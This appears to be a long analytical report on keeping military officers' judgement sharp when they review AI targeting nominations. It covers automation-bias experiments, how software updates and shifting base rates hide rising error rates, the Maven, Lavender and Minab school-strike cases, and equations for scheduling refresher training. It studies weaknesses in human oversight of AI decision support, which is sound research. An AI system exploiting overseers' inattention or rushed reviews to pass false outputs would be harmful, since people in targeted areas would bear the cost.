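The officer may learn little from experience because she gets so little feedback. A pilot can often see within moments that the aircraft is off course, but the officer may never find out who was inside a building. Bainbridge argued that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it works. By that argument, even thirty independent decisions a day might not keep the officer's judgement sound unless someone reviewed them with her.

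Neither the pilots nor the doctors in these studies had to make a legal judgement, so the officer's decline is a hypothesis. The Norwegian trial is a reason to doubt that any loss would be permanent. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people who hand one task to a machine turn their attention to other tasks. They consider this unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the skills people need if the machine is absent or misleading. An officer who no longer has to count vehicles could spend the time finding out who lives nearby, although she is less likely to do so if her commander expects a decision every two minutes.

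Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to this and other letters that their study was hypothesis-generating, and called for rigorous trials. A military trial could randomly assign officers with similar workloads either to approve the software's nominations or to identify targets unaided. Every few months, both groups would judge new recorded cases without the software. Examiners would score the identifications against the known facts, and lawyers who had not seen the software's recommendation would score the legal decisions and the reasons for them.

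The hypothesis would gain strong support if the officers who approved nominations declined more than the others, and would look doubtful if both groups changed by the same small amount. Retesting everyone after a few months without the software would help show whether any loss was temporary. The trial would need about 290 decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 per cent correct. It would need more if each officer made many of them, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

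Records of how often officers reject nominations would be a poor substitute. An officer who rejects almost none may have stopped checking, or the software may be very accurate.

### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend similar "AI-off" practice for doctors, in routine work or simulation. They also want hospitals to audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately, because a good combined result can hide a decline in unaided skill.

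Military units could do much of this with recorded cases, but they would have to hide all of the software's help. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off and the flight director on, which the researchers think probably isn't enough to keep pilots' instrument reading sharp. Likewise, if a drill hid the label "hostile" but left a threat score on the screen, the operator would still rely on the software for much of her judgment.

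The cases also need to vary, because pilots who practised familiar failures did no better on the failures in the simulator. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies to prepare operators for unforeseen faults, for instance by using rare events known to the instructor but not the trainee.

Practising without the software during real work can harm the people who depend on that work. In Poland, after doctors began using AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with the software and 22.4 per cent without it. If that gap was a real effect of the software, switching it off for one examination in ten would leave about three more patients in every thousand with an undetected adenoma. Switching off a weapon's classification software during an attack could lead to immediate deaths, so operators can practise much more safely on recorded cases during quiet shifts.

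However, they take time. In a unit of 120 operators, an hour of practice each per week would take up the equivalent of three full-time posts, not counting instructors. Lawyers would also have to prepare and mark the legal cases.

A cheaper method is to make operators enter their own judgement before the software shows its answer. This gives them practice on real cases and records how well they do unaided. But it slows every decision, and a busy operator may enter anything just to see the answer. Bainbridge noted a similar weakness in making operators keep a log, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

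None of these methods would work if the operator had no time to use her skill. Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would work for failures that develop within seconds and without warning. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. The operator at the airbase has twelve seconds, but she can follow the air traffic before the doubtful track appears. Practice in reading tracks by hand would help her most if her unit also expected her to read them that way throughout her shift, instead of waiting for a label.

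## AI-assisted targeting and systems that change after training

Practising without the software keeps up an officer's own skill at identifying targets, but it does not show her how often the software is wrong. That can change after her course, when engineers retrain the software or commanders move it to another theatre, so she may remember everything she was taught and still trust it in the wrong cases. In one set of experiments, some updates that made the software more accurate made people's decisions worse. Little is public about how American or Israeli forces prepare the users of their targeting tools for such changes.

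### How the error rate can change unnoticed

The officer described earlier reviews targets nominated by a decision-support system. The numbers here are invented. She learned on her course that 90 per cent of the nominations were correct, and her experience has since confirmed it. Engineers then retrain the model, the part of the software that learns from data, on a new set of images, and the share of correct nominations falls to 75 per cent. Of the next 200 nominations, about a week's work at 30 a day, 50 are false instead of 20.

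Her habits still fit the old error rate. Suppose she has time to investigate 40 of the 200 nominations thoroughly, picks them at random, and approves the rest after a glance. Before the update, she caught an average of 4 of the 20 false nominations and approved the other 16. Now she catches an average of 10 of the 50 and approves the other 40, although she has forgotten nothing and rejects more nominations than before.

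Those extra rejections are her only sign of the change, and she could easily mistake them for bad luck. Suppose she reports a problem whenever at least 5 of 20 investigated nominations are false. With the old software, chance alone would trigger a report about 4 per cent of the time. With the new software, she would report a problem only 59 per cent of the time. If she waited for 50 investigations and reported a problem when at least 10 were false, she would detect the change 84 per cent of the time, but that would take more than a week. Engineers who had tested the new version could have told her about the change on the first day.

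The share of correct nominations can also fall when nobody has touched the software. Let *b* be the share of objects in an area that are military, *s* the share of military objects that the software nominates, and *f* the share of civilian objects that it nominates by mistake. The share of nominations that are correct is

(*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose the software nominates 90 per cent of military objects and 1 per cent of civilian ones. In a desert where one object in ten is military, about 91 per cent of its nominations are correct. In a city where only one in thirty is military, the share is about 76 per cent, because there are many more civilian objects to mistake for targets. A commander can also reduce the share by lowering the score an object needs to be nominated. Neither change would appear in a log of software versions.

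### Better software, worse decisions

An update can also move a system's errors to cases where the officer does not look for them. In user studies in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), people labelled objects with advice from a program called Marvin, which was at first right 80 per cent of the time. For each object, they could accept Marvin's answer or choose a "compute" option that was always right but had a cost. To do well, they had to learn where Marvin went wrong and choose "compute" only there.

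The researchers then updated Marvin. Team performance improved when the new version was compatible with the old one, roughly meaning that it was still right in the cases where users had learned to trust it. Incompatible updates made the teams perform worse, even though Marvin had become more accurate.

The same thing could happen to the officer. Suppose 20 of the software's 200 nominations are false and all 20 are parked lorries, so she investigates every lorry and catches them all. After an update, only 15 of 200 nominations are false, but 10 of those are buildings, which she has learned to approve. She now approves 10 false targets instead of none, even though the software's accuracy has risen from 90 to 92.5 per cent.

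Performance in the experiment stabilised again after the disruption. The officer might need far longer to adjust, because she may never find out what was inside a building she approved as a target. People in the experiment also understood Marvin's errors more easily when the errors followed a simple, consistent rule, and errors in reading satellite images may follow no such rule. Labelling objects resembles verifying what a target is, which the law requires of her. The studies did not examine whether an update would distort her view of proportionality, although an update to software that estimates civilian harm plausibly could.

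Engineers can train a new model to stay correct on the cases the old one got right, but this usually makes it less accurate overall. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) note that an update may help on average and still hurt particular users, since people learn to trust different things. By adapting the training to individual users, they improved the trade-off between accuracy and consistency with the old model by around 20 per cent on average and by up to 300 per cent for some users. This approach would work badly in a shared targeting system, because two officers looking at the same images might receive different target nominations. It would be easier to adapt the refresher course to what each officer has learned to trust.

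### Training whenever the model changes

The US National Security Commission on AI, which reported to Congress in March 2021, recommended periodic refresher training for operators in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021). It also recommended retraining them when a system moves to a new setting or when engineers revise its model with new or additional data. The Commission included model revisions because an update may make the system behave in ways its operators do not know.

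The Commission also wanted operators of systems that classify things to learn basic measures of performance, including false positives and precision, which is the share of nominations that are correct. An officer who understood the formula above would expect more false nominations in the city without being told. Designers should make updates visible to users and have the system warn them when its surroundings differ greatly from those it was trained for.

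Military software often works in a chain. One program classifies objects, a second ranks them as targets and a third matches them with weapons. Horvitz and colleagues warn that improving one model in such a chain may make the overall result worse. The officer at the end of the chain may see the same screen as last week even though a model two steps earlier has changed, so her unit would need to hear about updates to programs she never uses.

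The advice is sound, but it gives no interval for the periodic training, no pass mark, and no rule for how large a revision has to be before operators retrain. If engineers revised a model every week, operators could not take a course each time. A practical compromise would be to run the old and new versions on the same recorded cases and see where they disagree. A few disagreements might need only a notice, while many would justify a drill built from those cases. A system that keeps learning in use has no release date to trigger training, so the unit using it would have to run these comparisons at regular intervals.

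In *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Ioana Puscas argues that a good interface can help people control a weapon but cannot guarantee that they do, and that they also need suitable training. The small symbol that marked doubtful labels at the airbase, for example, would have helped only operators who knew what it meant.

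### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence to help military staff find and rank targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do work with a team of 20 that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. They quote a post in which Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days.

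Neither figure shows how long anyone spends reviewing a target. Cooper was describing whole processes, and much of that work is gathering and sorting information. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel and had prepared at least some of the targets beforehand.

A search found no public document that sets out how Maven's users train, how often they must retrain, or how long they must spend on a target nomination. The Pentagon may well have internal courses and rules. Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover these matters, since Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, read it as excluding software like Maven.

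### The Israeli tools reported in 2024

Israeli forces have used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, in the war in Gaza. Accounts conflict on how carefully officers checked the results.

In April 2024 the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published allegations by six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that early in the war officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked as a suspected militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army approved wide use of Lavender after a check of several hundred cases found it about 90 per cent accurate, and that the number of people it marked depended on how broadly the army defined a militant.

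The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers' accounts concerned what people did in practice rather than what the rules required.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), their study of cadets, that early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. Relying on a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they say that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. This is the opinion of informed scholars, not the finding of an inquiry with access to the records. No published inquiry has established how long officers spent on each case, and little is known about their training.

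A sample measures accuracy for one definition of a militant at one time. If the officers' account is accurate, the army later broadened its definition, and the 90 per cent figure would soon have been out of date. An officer who still relied on it could, like the officer in the invented example, have had many more false nominations than she expected.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, reportedly killing about 120 children. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and had not released the results by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Most of what is publicly known about the findings comes from officials who later spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

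Those officials described a data failure. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. It adds that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

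People's expectations of the software also mattered. Some Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Maven had helped them do in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours. No one from the teams that work to reduce civilian harm reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

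The accounts do not cover when these staff last trained or whether anyone had ever taught them what Maven checks, so the case is not evidence of skill decay. The outdated information was in a database, and the staff's belief about Maven may have been wrong from the start.

The changes made to Maven afterwards are a clearer example of how training becomes outdated. Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies. A staff officer who learned in March that Maven does not look for stale intelligence would now be partly wrong. But an officer who hears only that it does may check less than she should, because nobody has published how many cases the new functions miss. NDTV reports that targeting experts have also suggested automatic checks against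 public maps. If the Pentagon added those, users would again have to learn what the checks do not catch.

### Who follows wrong advice

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting suggests that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it more. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who defended the department's policy on autonomous weapons.

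Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which these features were partly or entirely hidden, with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

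The researchers also scored each participant's familiarity with AI, knowledge of it and experience using it. The table gives the estimated chance that someone would change an answer after advice from an AI.

| Background in AI | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

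Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to overconfidence. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little overrate it, and those who know a lot have learned its limits.

The fall at the top is less certain than it appears in the table. The published equation gives 16 per cent for a combined score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9, where it gives about 19 per cent. The best-informed participants therefore seem to have relied on AI about as much as those with no background in it, though they may have relied on it more wisely. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were for the better rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 as their background in AI increased.

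Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. This is a reason to maintain operators' ability to read a track unaided, although a confident operator may also reject correct advice.

The experiment cannot show what happens when an operator's experience of a particular system goes out of date. Participants worked with their adviser for a few minutes and got no feedback after the practice rounds, so they could not learn when to trust it. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn's team cites, reports that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. An officer who has worked for a year with very good software may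 therefore be the least prepared for an update that makes it worse.

### Experiments with soldiers

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. When the researchers counted only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as practice scores and background in AI, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

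The researchers think West Point's teaching about AI may have helped its cadets, but they do not claim to have proved it. Once they had adjusted for other factors, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The academy also selects its students, and the civilians took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. None of the cadets took the test again, so the study does not show how long any benefit of their education would last.

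The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine even when it is right. This figure is probably too high because it seems to include rounds in which the AI merely confirmed an answer that was already right. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the cadets' total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice.

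Better evidence of distrust comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a *Journal of Conflict Resolution* article that rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the software's recommendation reduced this aversion. A Carnegie Endowment article (2026), apparently about the same research, adds that participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from the software rather than a human intelligence officer, but that giving them more detail removed the difference. The article reports no automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

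Of these experiments, the Israeli ones come closest to legal judgement, because participants had to consider harm to civilians as well as what the target was. But a low approval rate is only good if the rejected strikes should have been rejected. If the explanations made people more willing to approve every strike, including those based on false information, people would have rejected fewer sound strikes but approved more unsound ones. The experiments also measured how people treated an unfamiliar tool. Someone who starts out suspicious may stop checking after a few hundred correct nominations, which only a study lasting months could show.

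Surveys of attitudes are a weaker guide. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied what makes American service members trust AI in strategic decisions, but what officers say about trust may differ from what they do when a system nominates a target. The Australian Army Research Centre recorded both choices and reasons by giving participants an open-ended questionnaire immediately after an experiment on battlefield decisions. A test of legal judgement would also need to record reasons, since an officer can reject an unlawful target for a bad reason.

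### When a review lasts only seconds

Training can help an officer use a short review better, but the time she has limits how much it helps. After its update, the invented system makes 50 false nominations among 200. Suppose a thorough check takes three minutes, and 40 of the 50 are among the 60 nominated buildings. An officer who has trained on the new version knows this and checks the buildings first. An officer who hasn't trained on it chooses which nominations to check at random. Both approve whatever they have no time to check. If the commander allows an average of 20 seconds per nomination, each officer has 67 minutes in all, enough for 22 thorough checks. The table shows roughly how many of the 50 false nominations each would find.

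| | 20 seconds per nomination | 60 seconds per nomination |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the new version | 6 | 17 |
| Trained on the new version | 15 | 40 |

With 20 seconds per nomination, even the trained officer would approve 35 false targets. Tripling the time helps her far more than it helps her untrained colleague, because she knows what to focus on.

Some checks take only seconds. The cadets had at most ten seconds to compare a few features of an aircraft, and they seldom followed wrong advice afterwards. With enough practice, the operator at the airbase could probably compare a track's speed and height with those of an airliner in her twelve seconds. But to judge whether the expected harm to an apartment block is excessive, she would need to know who lives there and what the attack would achieve, and practice would not get her that information any faster.

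Diplomats and lawyers disagree about how much time a supervisor must have. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the law lecturer Elliot Winter describes proposals ranging from the ability to cancel or suspend an attack, through "sufficient time for deliberation", to direct control at all times. He prefers the stricter end. In April 2026, the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons issued a summary saying that people should be able to deactivate a weapon in a timely manner. An operator could meet that standard by pressing a button within twelve seconds, even if she did not have time to work out whether she should.

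Orders can also override good training. Kahn and colleagues note that if an organisation's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with the operator's bias. A commander who demands 180 decisions an hour is in effect ordering staff to trust the algorithm too much, however recently they were trained.

A unit could measure how long its officers need to check a target properly by giving them recorded cases on the current software, varying the time allowed, and noting when their decisions start to go wrong. If a proper check takes three minutes, one officer can make 20 an hour. If nominations arrive faster than that, the commander would have to limit them, add reviewers or accept that some targets must wait. The unit would have to repeat the measurement after a major update, because new kinds of error may take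 longer to spot.

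## Timing refresher training by predicted forgetting

A unit can plan training around a software update because it knows when the update will arrive. It has no such date for when an operator will forget how to read a track, so services usually retrain everyone at one fixed interval. That interval is too long for people who forget quickly and needlessly short for others. The alternative is to predict when each person will fall below standard and retrain them just before then. The US Army developed a way to forecast this for whole units in the 1980s, and the Air Force later developed an equation for individuals. In a trial with nursing students, schedules based on the equation maintained chest-compression skills about as well as refreshers every three months.

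### The Army's ten questions

*User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) describes the User's Decision Aid, a method for commanders who could not give every soldier refresher training on every task. Someone who knows a task answers up to ten questions about it, adds up the points and looks up the total in a table. The table gives the share of soldiers who could still do the task correctly after a given time without practice, up to a year. Soldiers forget tasks with lower totals faster.

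The questions ask whether soldiers have a job aid, such as printed instructions, and how good it is. They also cover the number and order of steps, whether each step leads naturally to the next, any time limit, and the thinking, manual skill and memorised facts the task requires. Some answers count far more than others. An excellent job aid is worth 56 points, and having no time limit is worth 40.

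Two of the tasks facing the operator at the airbase might score as follows.

| Question | Finding the raw track | Deciding what the track is |
|---|---|---|
| Job aid | None: 0 | None: 0 |
| Number of steps | Two to five: 14 | One: 25 |
| Order of steps | Fixed: 5 | Not applicable |
| Steps follow logically | Most do: 19 | Not applicable |
| Time limit | Hard to meet: 0 | Hard to meet: 0 |
| Thinking required | Simple: 28 | Very complex: 0 |
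| Facts to memorise | One to three: 18 | Four to eight: 13 |
| Difficulty of the facts | Easy: 31 | Somewhat hard: 12 |
| Skill of hand | None: 2 | None: 2 |
| Total | 117 | 52 |

In the manual's example, a task scores 140 points, and 36 per cent of soldiers can still do it after 16 weeks. Both of the operator's tasks score lower, so the predicted share would be smaller for each. A complete and clear instruction card beside the screen would raise the score for finding the raw track from 117 to 141. A card would help less with deciding what the track is because, as Rose and colleagues acknowledge, job aids do little for complex thinking.

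The method probably overestimates how well operators retain tasks that require judgement. It counts a step only if an observer can see it begin and end, so identifying a track counts as one step, however many facts the operator has to weigh. The task therefore gets the 25 points that the manual gives only to one-step tasks, and a decision about proportionality would get the same score.

Users also have to rate a task as it is tested, even if soldiers would perform it differently in combat. If the unit tested track identification without a time limit, the score would rise from 52 to 92 and the forecast would improve, but the operator would still have only twelve seconds in an attack.

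Rose and colleagues write that they used field tests of Army troops to derive and validate the method. But the manual gives no figures for how close the forecasts came, so a commander could not tell whether the true figure behind a forecast of 36 per cent might be 20 or 50. A unit could check the forecast by testing a sample of its soldiers after 16 weeks and comparing the result with the table.

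The researchers say the method cannot predict how any individual soldier will perform. If it predicts that 36 per cent of 120 operators can still do a task, the commander can expect about 43 to succeed but does not know which ones. The forecast uses only one fact about the soldiers, the time since they last did the task correctly, so a veteran and a beginner who both did it 16 weeks ago have the same predicted chance of success.

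### An equation for each person

The Air Force Research Laboratory wanted to forecast the performance of individuals and teams. Jastrzembski, Gluck and Gunzelmann (2006), in *Knowledge Tracing and Prediction of Future Trainee Performance*, started from an older formula in which performance rises with practice and falls with time. That formula wrongly favoured cramming over spaced practice, and its results correlated at only 0.49 with scores from a memory experiment that varied the spacing. The researchers changed how the formula handled forgetting, and the correlation rose to 0.96. Both figures measure how well the formulas fitted existing results, which is easier than forecasting new ones.

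The later version is called the Predictive Performance Equation. Collins, Sense and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Predictive Accuracy of Models of Learning and Retention*, set it out in five parts, of which the central one is

*M* = *N*ᶜ × *T*⁻ᵈ

*M* is the current strength of the skill, *N* is the number of times the person has practised, and *c* is a learning rate that the researchers fix at 0.1. Doubling *N* therefore raises *M* by about 7 per cent.

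*T* is the elapsed time, a weighted average of the times *t* since each practice session. The weight of session *i* is

*w*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ⁻ˣ ÷ (sum of *t*⁻ˣ over all sessions)

Recent sessions therefore count more. The usual setting for *x* is 0.6.

The exponent *d* is the decay rate, which depends on spacing:

*d* = *b* + *m* × average of [1 ÷ ln(gap + *e*)]

Here "gap" is the time between one session and the next, ln is the natural logarithm and *e* is about 2.718. Longer gaps make the fraction smaller, so the skill fades more slowly. Finally, the equation converts strength into a predicted success rate between 0 and 1:

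Performance = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[(τ − *M*) ÷ *s*])

A person whose strength equals τ succeeds half the time, and *s* sets how sharply the success rate changes around that point. The software estimates *b*, *m*, τ and *s* from a person's past scores.

Suppose two operators have each practised reading tracks four times, most recently 60 days ago. Operator A practised on four consecutive days and Operator B once every 30 days. The example uses the same invented values for both operators (*b* = 0.05, *m* = 0.2, τ = 0.5, *s* = 0.15) and measures time in days. Kumar, Benjamin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing models of learning and relearning in large-scale cognitive training data sets*, measure it in seconds, which would require different values.

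| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Days since each session | 60, 61, 62, 63 | 60, 90, 120, 150 |
| Elapsed time *T* | 61.5 | 98.1 |
| Average of 1 ÷ ln(gap + *e*) | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Decay rate *d* | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Strength *M* | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Predicted success | 50% | 79% |

For Operator A, 4 to the power of 0.1 is 1.149, and 61.5 to the power of −*d* is 0.435. Their product is a strength of 0.50, which equals τ, so A should now read half the tracks correctly.

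One day after their last session, A would have been slightly ahead, with a predicted 96 per cent against 92 for B. An examination at the end of the course would therefore have ranked A higher, although B was predicted to retain more over the following months. If the standard is 75 per cent, A needs a refresher after 13 days and B after about 122. A database that stores only the date of the last session would not show this difference.

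### How good the forecasts are

Collins and colleagues tested forecasts on 61 students who learned the English meanings of 30 Japanese words in three sessions over three weeks. They fitted the equation to the first session, used it to predict the second, and checked how often it gave a higher chance of recall to a word the student went on to remember than to one the student missed. It did so 89 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the practice schedule, when they combined each student's results on all 30 words, and 79 to 90 per cent of the time when they fitted each word separately. The equation needs plenty of data about a person, and an operator who takes one short test a year would supply very little.

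On some schedules the equation overestimated how accurate students' first answers would be in the third session. If the forecast is for someone who gets only one attempt, an error about first answers is the worst kind.

Jastrzembski and colleagues warn that forecasts may get worse when researchers move from the average of many teams to a single person, because the data get noisier. One bad night's sleep before a test can look like fast forgetting. Kumar and colleagues used data from online brain games that included gaps of more than two years, and they say the equation's designers did not intend it for breaks that extreme. An operator who returns from a long posting elsewhere should therefore take a test, whatever the forecast.

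Past scores may be more useful than dates for timing refresher training. *Estimating time-related decline from mathematics platform logs*, a study of thousands of online learners over periods of up to two weeks, found that earlier correct answers strongly predicted later ones, while elapsed time added little to the prediction. Time mattered more when the analysis left out rapid repetitions. With gaps of at least a day, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 3 per cent per day.

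### The resuscitation trials

Resuscitation suits the equation because a training manikin scores every attempt the same way. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, recruited 475 nursing students with valid basic life support certificates at ten American schools. The manikin scored chest compressions and ventilations (pumping air into the lungs) from 0 to 100, with 75 as the pass mark. Before any new training, every group's average was below the pass mark on both skills, at 55 to 62 for compressions and 16 to 23 for ventilations.

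The researchers randomly assigned the students to four sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart. At the start of the fourth session, the daily group averaged 90 for compressions and the quarterly group 81. This comparison favours daily training, however, because the daily group had last practised one day earlier and the quarterly group three months earlier.

*Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2022) reports the next phase, which tested the equation. Students refreshed their skills for a year, again in randomly assigned groups. Some came back every three months, some every six, and some on dates calculated for each of them with the equation. After each session, the software recalculated the student's forecast from all of that student's compression scores. A student whose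 score had not settled above 75 returned in a week. Otherwise the student returned on the day the score was forecast to drop to 75, or after six months if that came sooner. Nobody had to attend more than ten sessions.

Students who trained at short intervals lost a significant amount of compression skill in their first three or six months without practice, while those who trained at long intervals did not. Operators A and B in the example follow the same pattern, although the two groups of students did not have significantly different scores after the break.

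At the end of the year, students with personal schedules did about as well on compressions as those who refreshed every three months. Both groups scored roughly a third of a standard deviation higher than the six-month group. Scores in the personal group also varied less, which matters to a commander who needs every operator to meet a minimum standard.

The advantage over a six-month schedule was modest. Only 225 of the 475 students finished the year, mainly because the others had graduated and moved away. Laerdal, which makes the manikin, paid for the study, and three of the five researchers worked at the Air Force laboratory that developed the equation. No independent team has confirmed the result in the published work described here.

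The trial also doesn't show how much the equation itself contributed. Students with personal schedules waited an average of 129 days for their first refresher, but most waits were close to either a week or six months, the limits the researchers had set. If every wait had been at one of those limits, about three students in ten would have returned after a week and the rest after six months. A much simpler rule, bringing students back after a week if they fail a test and after six months if they pass, would have a similar effect, but no group in the trial followed it.

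Other resuscitation research gives no clear answer about the best interval. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between refreshers at three and six months. Gugelmin-Almeida, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *A novel retraining strategy of chest compression skills for infant CPR*, followed 118 healthcare students for a year and based each student's retraining on competence. Because the study was observational, it cannot separate the effect of good timing from that of more practice.

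### What a test after a refresher hides

In each session, the nursing students took a test before they practised. Many organisations instead test people after refresher training. In *Retention of military combat lifesaving skills during six months*, a study from Delft University of Technology and the institute TNO, Landman, de Vries and Binsch (2022) point out that a test taken then cannot show how much people had lost before the training.

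Suppose a group of operators reads 80 per cent of tracks correctly at the end of a course and 82 per cent after next year's refresher. Their records would suggest that they kept their skill all year, even if they had been reading only about 50 per cent correctly for months before the refresher.

Landman and colleagues therefore tested 40 Dutch soldiers who had trained as combat lifesavers, the first people to treat the wounded. The soldiers treated a medical mannequin in two 20-minute scenarios immediately after the course, and again two and six months later. The researchers asked them not to read about or practise the procedure in between. An instructor scored each action, and medical experts had decided beforehand which actions were critical.

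Performance had dropped after two months. After six months, the soldiers made almost six critical errors per scenario. The researchers recommended an extra refresher within two months of the course. These results may understate the loss, since each test also gave the soldiers some practice.

First aid under fire somewhat resembles the job at the airbase, because a lifesaver has to interpret signs, choose what to do first and work under time pressure. It is much less like judging proportionality, because the medical experts could list the right actions in advance, while a lawyer often has to weigh two harms that can't be measured in the same unit.

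### Building a test of legal judgement

Before a service could schedule training in legal judgement by predicted forgetting, it would need a way to measure that judgement, as the manikin does for resuscitation skills. An examiner could give an operator a timed test on recorded tracks at the start of an ordinary shift, without warning and before any refresher. If she knew the date, she could revise the night before, and her score would reflect revision she could not do before a real attack.

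The test would have to be long enough to distinguish competent operators from those whose skill has faded. In a hypothetical example, a competent operator handles 80 per cent of cases correctly, one whose skill has faded handles 60 per cent, and the pass mark is 70 per cent. The table gives each operator's chance of passing.

| | 10 cases | 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Competent operator (80%) | 88% | 96% |
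| Operator whose skill has faded (60%) | 38% | 13% |

A ten-case test would pass more than a third of the operators who need training. Forty cases at twelve seconds each take eight minutes plus pauses, so length is not a serious obstacle when the task is to identify a track. The examiner knows the correct answers because somebody later established what each aircraft was.

Legal cases take longer to write and to score. Five lawyers could each decide a case independently, with the same information. If at least four agreed that a decision was unlawful, examiners could mark it wrong. Cases that split the lawyers would go into group discussions, where operators could practise reasoning without being scored. The scored test would then contain mostly clear cases, so an operator could pass it while being poor at difficult ones. Examiners could reduce this problem by also scoring reasons, for example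 whether the operator considered the apartment block.

Operators should also not be able to memorise the answers. If each test draws ten cases at random from a bank of 200, an operator would on average see one case repeated from her previous test in every two tests. But operators may tell each other about the cases, and 120 operators taking one test each would between them see nearly every case in the bank. The Dutch researchers changed the story, the order of the scenarios and the place of the wound each time, but kept the required actions the same. A legal test should also change the right answer. The same descending track could be an airliner in one version and a missile in another, with only one detail of its route differing between them.

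Even with a good test, the equation's forecasts could be wrong. If this spring's cases are harder than last autumn's, the software will count the difference in scores as forgetting. The software also should not count an officer's approvals of a computer's nominations as practice in judgement. The equation doesn't account for changes in the task, so after a major update or new rules of engagement, a unit should set the old forecast aside and test again.

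Given these problems, a service would do better to start with a simple rule that brings operators back early if they fail a test and after a longer interval if they pass. The rule needs only one good test at a time. After a few years, the service could use the accumulated scores to check whether the equation would improve on it.

### Withdrawing access

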